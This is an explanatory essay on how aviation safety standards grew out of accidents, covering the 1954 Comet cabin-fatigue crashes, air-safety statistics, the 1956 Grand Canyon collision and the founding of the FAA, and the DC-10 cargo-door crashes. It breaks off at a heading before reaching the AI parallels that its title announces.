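# How aviation safety standards emerged from accidents, and what carries over to AI

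## How an accident becomes a rule, and how air safety is measured

Aviation safety standards are rules for designing, building, maintaining and flying aircraft, and for directing air traffic. Governments wrote many of these rules in response to particular crashes, after investigators had worked out the causes. According to MIT News, airline passengers are now about 39 times safer per boarding than they were between 1968 and 1977.

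### Who can order what

A regulator is the government body that makes and enforces safety rules. In the United States it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service until the regulator has certified that its design meets the rules. Airlines and pilots need certification too. If the regulator later learns of a fault in an airliner, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify every aircraft of that type.

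An independent investigator has no such powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds the causes of accidents and issues safety recommendations, which the regulator, manufacturer or airline that receives them may refuse.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency through which 193 states agree on common aviation standards. It neither certifies aircraft nor grounds airlines. Its standards for investigating accidents form Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and that others decide blame and liability. ICAO normally takes part in an investigation only if the state in charge asks for help.

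The manufacturer and the airline have the aircraft, the drawings and most of the engineers. They can also act sooner than anyone else, since an airline doesn't need permission to stop flying an aircraft type it distrusts.

Together these bodies run a loop of five steps. Someone reports an accident or a close call, an investigator finds out why it happened, the investigator recommends a change, the regulator makes the change binding, and somebody confirms that manufacturers and airlines have complied. Any of these steps can fail. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible, but IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that states had completed only 63% of their reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations, and only 19% in Africa.

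### The Comet crashes of 1954

The British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners at the time. To keep passengers comfortable, the cabin had to hold air at about 8.25 pounds per square inch above the outside pressure, roughly 50% more than usual.

On 10 January 1954, a British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) Comet broke up near the island of Elba about twenty minutes after leaving Rome, killing all 35 people on board. The crew's last radio message stopped in mid-sentence. The fullest account of what followed is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of a public inquiry led by a judge, Lord Cohen. News reached the ministry's accident inspectors about two hours after the crash, and two of them left for Italy that evening.

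BOAC suspended its Comet services at once. The minister could have withdrawn the type's certificate of airworthiness but left it in force. A committee was formed of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, to which the minister had delegated technical requirements for aircraft. They listed every possible cause they could imagine, including fire, gusts, faulty controls and cracks in the wing, and modified the aircraft to guard against each. They thought fire was the most likely cause. Nobody seriously suspected the metal of the cabin, because de Havilland had pressurised a test section about 18,000 times before it cracked, and the company planned on a working life of about 10,000 flights.

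Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, on charter to South African Airways, broke up near Naples at about the same height and the same time after leaving Rome, and 21 people died. This time the minister withdrew the certificate. Lord Cohen blamed no one for the decision to resume flights, reasoning that no country then grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident. But the engineers had made their changes before anyone knew the cause, and those changes did not address it.

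The government's Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough took over the technical investigation. On 18 April its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue. Fatigue is the weakening of metal by repeated loads much smaller than the steady load it could bear.

The engineers sank a used Comet in a tank, with its wings sticking out, and filled the cabin and the tank with water at the same time so that the weight of the water would not strain the structure. Then they pumped extra water into the cabin to reproduce the pressure of one flight, let it out, and repeated the cycle, flexing the wings as gusts would. About every thousand cycles, they raised the pressure to a third above the flight level. If they had used air, a failing cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. Water hardly compresses, so a burst is mild and the evidence survives.

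This aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, the skin tore open from the corner of a window. The total of 3,060 was less than a third of the life de Havilland expected. Strain gauges near a matching window then indicated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin, around two thirds of what would break the metal in a single pull. De Havilland's calculated figure of 28,000 was an average over two or three inches of skin, so it did not show the higher stress at the edge.

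The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet, but investigators needed the wreckage to tell whether it had destroyed the one off Elba. Royal Navy ships were searching the seabed there with underwater television, a first for this kind of search, and by the end of August they had raised about 70% of the aircraft by weight. Scratches and paint marks showed that pieces of the cabin had struck the wings while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst first. After Farnborough reviewed the pattern of the wreckage and moved the search back along the flight path, an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two aerial windows in it. The break had started in this piece, and a bolt hole by the corner of one window showed signs of fatigue.

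Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, doubted the fatigue explanation for a while. He thought that if a Comet cabin typically lasted 3,000 flights, two failures at 1,290 flights (Elba) and 900 (Naples) were improbable. Farnborough answered that nominally identical structures under high stress vary in fatigue life by at least nine to one, whereas these three cabins differed by little more than three to one. Tye could name no other cause, and Lord Cohen accepted fatigue for Elba. Cohen said only that the same cause was at least possible for Naples, where the wreck lay too deep to raise. He left in place an Indian court's finding that a thunderstorm had brought down another Comet near Calcutta in 1953.

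De Havilland's own fatigue test was misleading because the company ran it on a section that it had already pressurized to twice the working pressure to prove its strength. That overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which relieved the stress there in every later cycle. No Comet in service had undergone such an overload. Lord Cohen's advisers considered this at least a partial explanation for the misleading result; the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a much later account, treats it as the main one.

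Lord Cohen could only recommend changes. He asked for detailed stress measurements and for tests on complete cabins, probably two for each new design, one for strength and the other for repeated loading. The Air Registration Board had already promised this during the hearings. On 16 February 1955, the minister told the House of Commons that the government accepted every recommendation (Hansard, 1955). From 1 July 1956, the British airworthiness requirements included a repeated-loading test on a complete pressure cabin that had not been used for strength tests. This last condition addressed a flaw in the Comet's testing, which had used the same cabin for strength tests and then for repeated loading.

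A redesigned Comet had to be certified again before it could carry passengers. The type returned to airline service four years after the grounding, as the Comet 4. Farnborough meanwhile kept testing old Comet cabins, and *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) compared the results with those of the earlier tests.

The rule came two and a half years after the Elba crash, and a second crash happened in between. Accident investigators in the British system of 1954 were also not independent, because one ministry controlled the inspectors, the certificate and the power to call an inquiry.

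### Accidents, incidents and near misses

Counting accidents requires a definition, and the one most states share is in ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the current edition of Annex 13, which ICAO first adopted in 1951. For an aircraft with people on board, an accident is an event between the moment anyone boards intending to fly and the moment everyone has left, with at least one of these results:

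- Someone dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, touching any part of it or standing in its jet blast. Natural causes and injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other do not count.
- The aircraft suffers damage that weakens its structure or harms its performance and would normally require major repair. Damage confined to a single engine does not count, nor do burst tyres or small dents.
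- The aircraft is missing, or nobody can reach it.

An injury counts as fatal if the person dies within thirty days of the accident. Serious injuries include most broken bones, so a flight on which turbulence breaks a passenger's ankle is an accident even if the aircraft is undamaged.

An incident is any event, other than an accident, that affects or could affect the safety of an aircraft's operation. It is serious if there was a high probability of an accident, and ICAO notes that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. The everyday term "near miss" has much the same meaning, describing an incident that would have been an accident if one or two circumstances had been different. Near misses are valuable to investigators because they can expose the same faults as a crash, and the witnesses survive.

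### Choosing a denominator

A count of accidents means little without knowing how much flying took place. Air safety is therefore usually measured as a rate, such as the fatal accident rate, which is the number of fatal accidents per flight or per hour flown. Other rates divide deaths by the number of passengers who board or by the miles they travel.

The right divisor for an accident rate depends on where the danger comes from. The Elba Comet's cabin wore out because it was pressurised once on each of 1,290 flights, not because it flew for 3,681 hours. Much of the danger in ordinary flying also comes once per flight. The most common accidents of 2025 on IATA's list were tail strikes, landing gear failures, runway excursions and damage on the ground. If all the risk lay in take-off and landing, an airline that replaced its 500-mile routes with 5,000-mile ones would cut its deaths per passenger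 mile by nine tenths without making any landing safer. In *Airline Safety*, Arnold Barnett (2018), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has worked on measures of air safety for many years, calls deaths per passenger mile a "troubled statistic".

Even the choice between flights and boardings matters. Barnett (2015) gives both for passengers on US airlines:

| Period | Death risk per flight | Death risk per boarding |
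|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 2007–15 | 1 in 56.1 million | 1 in 127.2 million |

The risk per flight fell by a factor of 56.1 ÷ 2.9, or about 19, and the risk per boarding fell by a factor of 127.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 58. Both measures cover the same airlines in the same years, but the per-boarding measure shows three times as much progress.

The gap comes from the size of the aircraft that crashed. If risk per flight means the chance of dying on a flight picked at random, a crash counts the same whether the aircraft carried 40 people or 400. Risk per boarding counts each death, so it depends on how many people were on board. Dividing risk per boarding by risk per flight shows that, weighted by the share of passengers who died, the fatal flights of 1994–96 carried about 1.3 times the average number of passengers, and those of 2007–15 less than half the average.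 Part of the 58-fold gain therefore comes from smaller aircraft crashing rather than from fewer crashes. Risk per flight is the better guide to how well airlines prevent crashes, while risk per boarding describes what happened to the average traveller.

### The fall in risk since 1968

In 2024, Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, a former MIT student, published worldwide estimates of the risk of death per boarding on scheduled flights. ScienceAlert reported the figures up to 2007, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* has the later ones.

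| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Barnett's summary is that the risk halves every decade. The table supports this, though the fall was if anything slightly faster, since a 39-fold drop between periods centred about 47 years apart means the risk halved every nine years on average. The pace varied, with risk falling by a factor of only 1.7 between the second and third rows but 2.9 between the fourth and fifth. The table doesn't show why the risk fell, which is harder to establish.

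A world average also doesn't show how widely risk varies between countries. For 2008–15, Barnett put the risk per boarding at 1 in 20 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 1 million on airlines from the least developed countries.

### The figures for 2025, and what one crash does to them

Two organisations publish worldwide figures each year. ICAO released its latest safety report in July 2026, four months after IATA released its own.

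| | ICAO 2024 | ICAO 2025 | IATA 2024 | IATA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 | 244 | 394 |

ICAO and IATA disagree on whether fatal accidents went up or down, and they count different things. ICAO covers scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kilograms. IATA uses about the same weight limit but includes charter flights, which probably explains some of the extra fatal crashes in its 2025 count. IATA counts an accident without deaths only if it causes major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, so its total excludes the broken ankle. It has not raised the $1 million threshold for inflation since 2005, so less severe damage now qualifies. IATA counts only deaths on board, while ICAO also includes people killed on the ground.

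The two agree on deaths because of a single flight. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation calculates that these 260 deaths made up 67% of ICAO's total for the year. ICAO's fatal accident rate fell by 60% in 2025, from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, while deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78. Without the crash there would have been 127 deaths, or about 26 per billion passengers, and both measures would have improved steeply.

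Counts of fatal accidents vary less from year to year than counts of deaths, but they are small enough for luck to matter. IATA's average over the past five years is six a year. If accidents happen independently at that rate, the standard deviation is the square root of six, about 2.4, so chance will often produce a year with four or eight. A rise from seven to eight is no evidence that flying became more dangerous. IATA's five-year rolling averages are steadier, and they went from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

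Barnett prefers to compare whole decades for the same reason. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) gives the example of 2017, when 12 people died in air travel, and 2018, when 473 did.

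## The Grand Canyon collision of 1956 and the creation of the FAA

The danger that killed 128 people over the Grand Canyon in 1956 was already well known, unlike the weakness in the Comet's cabin. Six months earlier, a study group had told the US government that its management of air traffic was close to breaking down. The civil agency in charge lacked the money to replace its equipment and the authority to settle disputes with the military over airspace.

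### Federal regulation before 1956

The early aviation industry asked for federal regulation. In the early 1920s no federal agency inspected aircraft or tested pilots, so insurers did it themselves. Industry leaders believed that flying would never reach its commercial potential unless the government raised safety standards, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission records that some opponents distrusted government interference and others wanted to leave regulation to the states. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to study the question. It favoured federal rules, and Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

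Under the Act, the Department of Commerce licensed pilots, certified aircraft, ran the airway beacons and investigated accidents. It therefore investigated crashes that its own rules or beacons might have helped to cause. This led to a public dispute after a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) DC-2 crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, on 6 May 1935, killing five of the eight people on board, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's Bureau of Air Commerce blamed the Weather Bureau for a bad forecast, and the pilot and TWA's ground staff for errors of judgement. A year later, a Senate committee blamed faulty navigational aids, which were the Bureau of Air Commerce's responsibility. The FAA's historical chronology includes both findings without endorsing either, and says the dispute helped bring about the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938.

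That Act created an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, with an Air Safety Board inside it to investigate accidents. Two years later, in 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt divided the work between two bodies. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), back inside the Department of Commerce, controlled traffic and certified pilots and aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote the safety rules, investigated accidents and regulated fares and routes. Woolard points out in the history thesis *Divided by Design* (2026) that the CAB had to judge after each crash whether its own rules had been good enough. The military ran a separate traffic control system.

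### How controllers kept aircraft apart

Pilots in 1956 flew under one of two sets of rules. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot filed a flight plan, and controllers kept the aircraft clear of other instrument flights on the controlled airways. Under visual flight rules, which applied only in good weather, pilots had to see and avoid other aircraft themselves.

Controllers had radar only around large airports. Elsewhere they worked out an aircraft's position from the times and heights its crew reported by radio. Milner and Garonzik (1983) explain in *FAA's Silver Anniversary*, an issue of the agency's staff magazine, that controllers could not place an aircraft to within five miles this way. They therefore kept aircraft at the same height at least ten minutes apart, which is 48 nautical miles at an airliner's speed of 288 knots. As aircraft got faster, the ten-minute gap took up more of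 the airway.

### The collision of 30 June 1956

According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, TWA Flight 2, a Lockheed Super Constellation with 70 people on board, left Los Angeles for Kansas City at 9:01 a.m. United Air Lines Flight 718, a Douglas DC-7 with 58 on board, left for Chicago three minutes later. Both crews had filed instrument flight plans, TWA for 19,000 feet and United for 21,000. Both also planned to leave the controlled airways after the first stretch and fly direct, as the rules allowed, because the airways beyond California followed a longer route. Their planned routes crossed near the Grand Canyon, with 2,000 feet of vertical separation.

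At 9:21 the TWA crew asked for 21,000 feet to get out of turbulence, or else for "1,000 on top", meaning at least 1,000 feet above the clouds. The Los Angeles controller consulted a colleague in Salt Lake City, who answered that the two courses crossed and the aircraft were "right together". The Los Angeles controller refused 21,000 feet but approved 1,000 on top. TWA's radio operator relayed this to the crew, adding that United 718 was at 21,000 feet, and the crew read the message back.

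The approval let TWA climb to the altitude it had earlier been refused, 21,000 feet, which was 1,000 feet above the clouds. Because "1,000 on top" was a visual clearance, controllers were no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft away from United 718. The TWA crew knew about the United flight, but according to Milner and Garonzik, nobody told the United crew about TWA's new altitude.

Just before ten o'clock, both crews reported that they were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line, a radio bearing from Winslow, Arizona, at 10:31. The Salt Lake City controller had both reports by about 10:13 and warned neither crew. The rules did not require a warning because both aircraft were in uncontrolled airspace. The CAA later argued that traffic information would have been of little use there because controllers did not know about so many of the aircraft. That is a fair reason for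 not promising to keep aircraft apart, but in this case the controller knew about both and had about eighteen minutes to warn them.

At about 10:31 the DC-7's left wing struck the top of the Constellation's rear fuselage. The collision took less than half a second, and nobody survived. It was then the deadliest airline accident in history.

### What the investigators concluded

The CAB found no reliable eyewitnesses, so its investigators reconstructed the collision from the wreckage. They found the Constellation's red paint on the DC-7's wing and cuts from the DC-7's propeller in the Constellation's fuselage. They concluded that the pilots "did not see each other in time to avoid the collision" and that nobody could determine why. Clouds might have hidden one aircraft from the other, or the crews might have been busy with cockpit work or showing passengers the canyon. The CAB also listed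 the limited view from the cockpits, the limits of human eyesight, and a shortage of traffic information caused by too few facilities and staff.

The sightseeing explanation has been stated with more certainty over time. Milner and Garonzik state as fact that both pilots told controllers before take-off that they would detour over the canyon if the weather allowed. The investigators treated a detour only as a possibility. Both aircraft were about three and a half minutes behind their estimates. A scenic detour would explain the delay, but so would weaker tailwinds or a course around the clouds.

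Looking out of the window is a poor defence against collision, even for an attentive crew. When two aircraft fly straight at steady speeds on a collision course, the direction from one to the other stays the same, so each crew sees the other aircraft as a motionless spot on the windscreen. The spot's width is inversely proportional to the time left before impact. It looks a tenth as wide ten seconds before impact as it does one second before, so most of the growth comes too late to help.

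The CAB's report noted the lack of apparent motion. The board still defended "see and be seen" as necessary until better technology arrived, and its report made no recommendations.

### Two years of reform

The CAA had shrunk in the early 1950s. In the 1954 fiscal year the government cut its budget by $20 million, to $115.9 million, and eliminated 1,500 posts. By 1955 it had as many staff as in 1947, though airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949.

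Congress reversed this within weeks of the collision. That July, the CAA's administrator, Charles Lowen, obtained money from the Senate Appropriations Committee for 82 long-range radars and several hundred more radio beacons. According to the FAA, funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million in the fiscal year that ended on the day of the collision to $75 million in the next. In November the CAA ordered 23 radars with a range of 200 miles, its largest electronics purchase up to then.

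The rules changed more slowly. On 1 December 1957 the CAA declared all airspace over the continental United States at and above 24,000 feet a control area, except for zones already restricted or prohibited. But pilots could still fly there visually in clear weather, and controllers could guarantee separation only between aircraft on instrument flight plans. The control area also began 3,000 feet above the height of the Grand Canyon collision, so seventeen months after the crash, two airliners could still have collided over the canyon in the same way.

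In February 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan the country's aviation facilities. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, Curtis proposed a temporary Airways Modernization Board in April 1957 to develop one traffic control system for civil and military aircraft, and Congress created it that August. In May 1957 he recommended a permanent, independent Federal Aviation Agency. Curtis observed that most of the existing system was two decades old, from the days of the DC-3, which cruised at about 160 miles per hour. He expected take-offs and landings to rise from 65 million in 1956 to 115 million in 1975.

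Eisenhower had planned to send Congress a bill for the new agency in January 1959. On 21 April 1958 an Air Force fighter collided with a United DC-7 near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May a military jet trainer hit a Capital Airlines Viscount over Brunswick, Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the next day. In his *Special Message to the Congress* of 13 June, Eisenhower (1958) explained that the Maryland collision had made the matter too urgent to wait for the next session. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, 94 days after Monroney introduced the bill.

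In the meantime, on 28 May 1958, the CAB had allowed the CAA to ban visual flight, whatever the weather, on chosen routes between 17,000 and 35,000 feet. The CAA opened five of these routes on trial on 15 June. Every aircraft on them needed a controller's prior approval, an arrangement known as positive control.

### What the new agency could do

The Federal Aviation Agency took over fully on 31 December 1958 and became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967. The table shows how the main safety functions moved.

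| From | Safety rules | Civil traffic control | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Department of Commerce | Airlines from 1935, the department from 1936 | Department of Commerce |
| 1938 | Civil Aeronautics Authority | Civil Aeronautics Authority | Air Safety Board |
| 1940 | CAB | CAA | CAB |
| 1958 | FAA | FAA | CAB |

The Act's largest change was in military flying. The CAA had previously had to take airspace disputes with the armed forces to interdepartmental committees, which could deadlock for years. Congress gave the FAA's administrator control over the use of the country's airspace, with power to regulate civil and military operations in it, and told the agency to develop a single traffic control system for both. Milner and Garonzik add that nobody else in the executive branch could overrule the administrator on safety. By the end of 1960, the agency had returned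 about 25,100 square miles of restricted or prohibited airspace to common use, while about 123,700 stayed restricted.

Congress also charged the FAA with promoting aviation, so the conflict of interest in the 1926 Act remained. Curtis had wanted the agency to investigate accidents as well. Eisenhower proposed a compromise: the FAA would collect the facts and the CAB would decide the cause. Congress left investigation with the CAB but allowed the FAA to take part. The NTSB took over investigations in 1967.

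The new powers did not stop collisions at once. On 16 December 1960 a United DC-8 and a TWA Super Constellation collided over New York, and 134 people died.

### Did the crash create the FAA?

Popular accounts usually attribute the FAA's creation to the collision. Jalopnik's *The 70-Year-Old Plane Disaster That Led To The Creation Of The FAA*, for example, gives it as the primary reason.

That is hard to accept as it stands, because the government was already working on air traffic problems before the collision. In January 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired Eisenhower's committee on government organisation, complained that nobody had looked properly at the future of air transport. The government then hired William Barclay Harding, an investment banker, to lead a study. On 31 December 1955 Harding's group reported that the need to improve air traffic management had become critical. The CAA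 published its first five-year modernisation plan the same month. In February 1956 Eisenhower appointed Curtis, and the CAB, worried by the number of near misses, offered immunity to pilots who reported them. A House subcommittee opened hearings on the government's role in aviation on 25 June, five days before the collision.

Despite these efforts, nobody can know whether Curtis would have recommended a new agency, or whether Congress would have accepted one, without the collision. Harding's group had asked for a presidential adviser, and Curtis did not recommend a new agency until ten months after the crash. The idea was not new, though, since a federal commission had proposed an independent agency in 1935 and Congress had created one in 1938.

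The crash had its clearest effect on funding, which rose from $16 million to $75 million in one year. Officials already knew that the airways needed long-range radar, but the cost had put them off. Some of the increase may have been coming anyway, because the CAA's five-year plan began with fiscal 1957, but a rise that large is hard to explain without the collision.

The collisions of 1958 influenced the timing of the Act more than the Grand Canyon collision did. In August 1957 Congress had asked to receive a plan for an independent agency by 15 January 1959, and Eisenhower wrote that he had intended to meet that request early in the next session. The Las Vegas and Maryland collisions brought the law forward by at least several months. They were also a better argument for the agency's new powers, since each involved a military jet and an airliner. Both aircraft in the Grand Canyon collision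 were civil, and civil controllers knew about both. The most direct remedy for that kind of accident was to ban visual flight on busy high-altitude routes, and the CAB authorised the ban under the old law, three months before Eisenhower signed the new one.

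## The DC-10 cargo door and the case for an independent investigator

When the NTSB took over accident investigation in 1967, Congress placed it inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Five years later an American Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door in flight and landed safely. Within four weeks, the NTSB told the FAA what to change. The FAA did not order the changes, and in March 1974 another DC-10 lost its door in much the same way, killing 346 people.

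### A door that could look locked

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was a three-engined, wide-body airliner that entered service in August 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed outwards on it and only the latches held it shut. An electric actuator drove four hooked latches around rollers on the door sill. When the latches closed fully, their linkage moved past dead centre, and pressure on the door then pushed the linkage against fixed stops. If the actuator stopped short of that point, the load passed back through it to the two quarter-inch bolts that fixed it to the door.

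The door had safeguards against incomplete latching. Once the latches had closed, a ground worker pulled down an outside handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. If a latch was out of place, the pins would not go in, the handle would not go down, and the open vent would keep the aircraft from pressurising. But a single linkage operated the pins, the vent and the light, so a fault in it could defeat all three.

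### Flight 96

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973) is the main account of the first accident. On 12 June 1972, a ramp worker at Detroit could not move the handle of the rear cargo door with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. The handle went down, but the vent door sat slightly crooked. He showed it to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure, and the warning light stayed off.

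At 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the bolts sheared and the door blew off. The hold lost its pressure at once, while the cabin above was still pressurized. Unlike other holds on the DC-10, this one had no vents to the cabin to let the pressure even out, and the floor collapsed into it. The control cables to the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, and the collapse broke some and jammed others. The pilots lost the rudder and the rear engine, and the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, barely responded. They got back to Detroit and landed at about 160 knots, steering on the runway with uneven reverse thrust. All 67 people on board survived, eleven with minor injuries.

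Factory tests showed how the door had appeared locked when it was not. A force of about 120 pounds on the handle bent the mechanism enough for the handle to go down and the vent to close without the pins engaging. The bent part also touched the arm of the warning-light switch, which needed to move less than an eighth of an inch to operate the switch.

The latches had stopped short because low voltage weakened the actuator's motor. McDonnell Douglas already knew of this problem from three airlines, and on 30 May it had issued a service bulletin recommending thicker wire. Airlines need not follow a service bulletin unless a regulator makes it compulsory, and American had not yet fitted the wire when the door came off thirteen days later. A cargo hatch had already blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

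### The FAA's agreement with McDonnell Douglas

The NTSB adopted two recommendations eleven days after the accident and published them on 6 July. In *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), the board asked the FAA to require:

- a lock that made it physically impossible to put the handle and vent door in their locked positions unless the pins were fully engaged;
- vents between the cabin and the rear hold.

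The new lock would keep an aircraft from pressurising if its door was unlatched. The vents would help an aircraft survive a loss of pressure in the hold, whatever the cause.

The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, answered the next day in a letter that the NTSB printed with its report. He wrote that airlines were already testing the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the changes specified in two service bulletins within 300 hours. He thought full venting might not be feasible but promised to consider it. He did not mention a support plate that McDonnell Douglas had specified four days earlier, in a third bulletin, to stop people from forcing the handle.

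His letter also did not mention an airworthiness directive that FAA staff had been preparing. The agency's western regional office had begun work on it, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), when Shaffer intervened and reached an agreement with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. Under this "gentleman's agreement", as it became known, the company would run its own campaign to modify the fleet, and the FAA would issue no directive. In its later account of the accidents, the FAA calls an arrangement like this unprecedented for such an urgent safety problem.

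Nobody has firmly established why the two sides preferred it. The encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* points to the FAA's second duty, to promote aviation, and argues that a public directive would have helped the rival manufacturer Lockheed. The FAA also mentions the fierce competition for wide-body sales at the time. McDonnell Douglas had given no official explanation when Time published *The Great DC-10 Mystery* in 1974, so the commercial motive is a plausible inference.

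In his defence, Shaffer said that a service bulletin works as well as a directive, but House subcommittee records cited by Time show that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months after the bulletin. The NTSB, which could not compel the FAA to act, wrote to it again in February 1973 and suggested that even partial venting might save some of the control cables.

### The warning from Convair

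Another warning came from Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage. On 27 June 1972 he wrote a memo to his superior, J. B. Hurt. As quoted in MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, Applegate thought it "inevitable" that cargo doors would come open in the years ahead, and he expected this to usually destroy the aircraft. Convair did not pass the warning to the FAA. *DC-10 Case* attributes this partly to a clause in Convair's contract with McDonnell Douglas.

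The NTSB had adopted its recommendations four days before Applegate wrote the memo that is often treated as the great missed chance, so the FAA already knew about the lock and the floor. But it did not know that an engineer inside the programme expected fatal crashes, and that judgement would have made an informal agreement harder to defend.

### Flight 981

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris Orly for London. It was full because a British Airways strike had sent passengers to other airlines. About ten minutes after take-off, at 11,000 to 12,000 feet, the rear cargo door came off. The aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, according to *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, a summary by the French investigation bureau (BEA). All 346 people on board died.

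Once again the latches had not closed fully. The French commission of inquiry, whose findings appear in English in *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), could not establish why, because searchers never found the actuator's motor. Someone had adjusted the locking pins so that they stuck out too little, and set the warning switch so that the light went out too early. The FAA suspects that the ground worker forced the handle, as at Detroit. But he reported no difficulty, and the French tests showed that with these settings and no support plate, the handle would go down without unusual force.

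The support plate was missing, although McDonnell Douglas's records showed that the factory had fitted it and three inspectors had signed for the work. John Brizendine, the president of the Douglas division, admitted this at congressional hearings and said the company had no explanation yet, Time reported. The door had a small window through which staff could check the pins, but nobody looked through it at Orly, and the commission judged it too narrow for an easy inspection.

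The physics of the two accidents was nearly identical. The French analysis, translated in *4.1 Analysis of the process of ejection of the aft cargo door* (2008), puts the pressure difference at 4.7 to 5.2 pounds per square inch when the door opened in the second accident. After Windsor, McDonnell Douglas had calculated that about 4.5 pounds per square inch would break the bolts. The sudden load on the floor was about 3.6 tonnes per square metre, similar to that on Flight 96.

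The floor above the hold was carrying less weight on Flight 96, where that section was an empty lounge without seats, than on Turkish Airlines Flight 981, where it held rows of occupied seats. Six passengers on Flight 981 fell out with two sets of seats, and the heavier damage left the crew unable to regain control. BEA attributes the different outcomes to this difference in load. Flight 96 was therefore a near miss as well as an accident, since it could have ended as Flight 981 did if the cabin above the hold had been full.

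### Would an order have prevented the crash?

The FAA issued a directive by telegram on 6 March 1974, three days after the crash. The directive, *AD 74-08-04* (1974), required airlines to make its first changes before flying the aircraft again. McDonnell Douglas had designed all the main changes to the door before the crash.

| Change to the door | Company bulletin | FAA order |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker wire for the latch motor | 30 May 1972 | 6 March 1974 |
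| Plate to stop people forcing the handle | 3 July 1972 | 6 March 1974 |
| Redesigned "closed loop" lock | 25 October 1973 | 22 March 1974 |

The redesigned lock would have met the NTSB's 1972 recommendation. In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), the board told the FAA that the directive of 6 March was the agency's first mandatory action on the door and still fell short. The FAA ordered the new lock the same day. The directive also gave airlines 30 days to rewire the warning system. The Turkish aircraft had lacked part of that modification, a light to show the person closing the door that the actuator had finished its travel.

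The FAA is now unsure that a directive in 1972 would have prevented the crash, because the aircraft's records wrongly showed the required work as complete. That doubt is reasonable for the support plate, since an FAA inspector who checked only the paperwork would not have noticed it was missing, although one who looked at the door would have.

This doubt applies less to the directive the NTSB had wanted. A lock that physically could not be closed on unlatched hooks would have depended less on correct adjustment and on the ground crew. Vents might have saved the aircraft even with the door gone, but it is uncertain whether McDonnell Douglas could have designed and fitted adequate ones in 21 months. The FAA did not order stronger or better-vented floors until 1975, when it required them on the DC-10, the Lockheed L-1011, the Boeing 747 and the Airbus A300.

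The French commission recommended that regulators use airworthiness directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, whatever the cost. The FAA later tightened its certification rules, requiring new airliners to survive the sudden opening of a hole of up to 20 square feet, roughly the size of the DC-10's door. The rules also required that outward-opening doors keep the cabin from reaching an unsafe pressure unless they were fully locked.

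### The use of an investigator without powers

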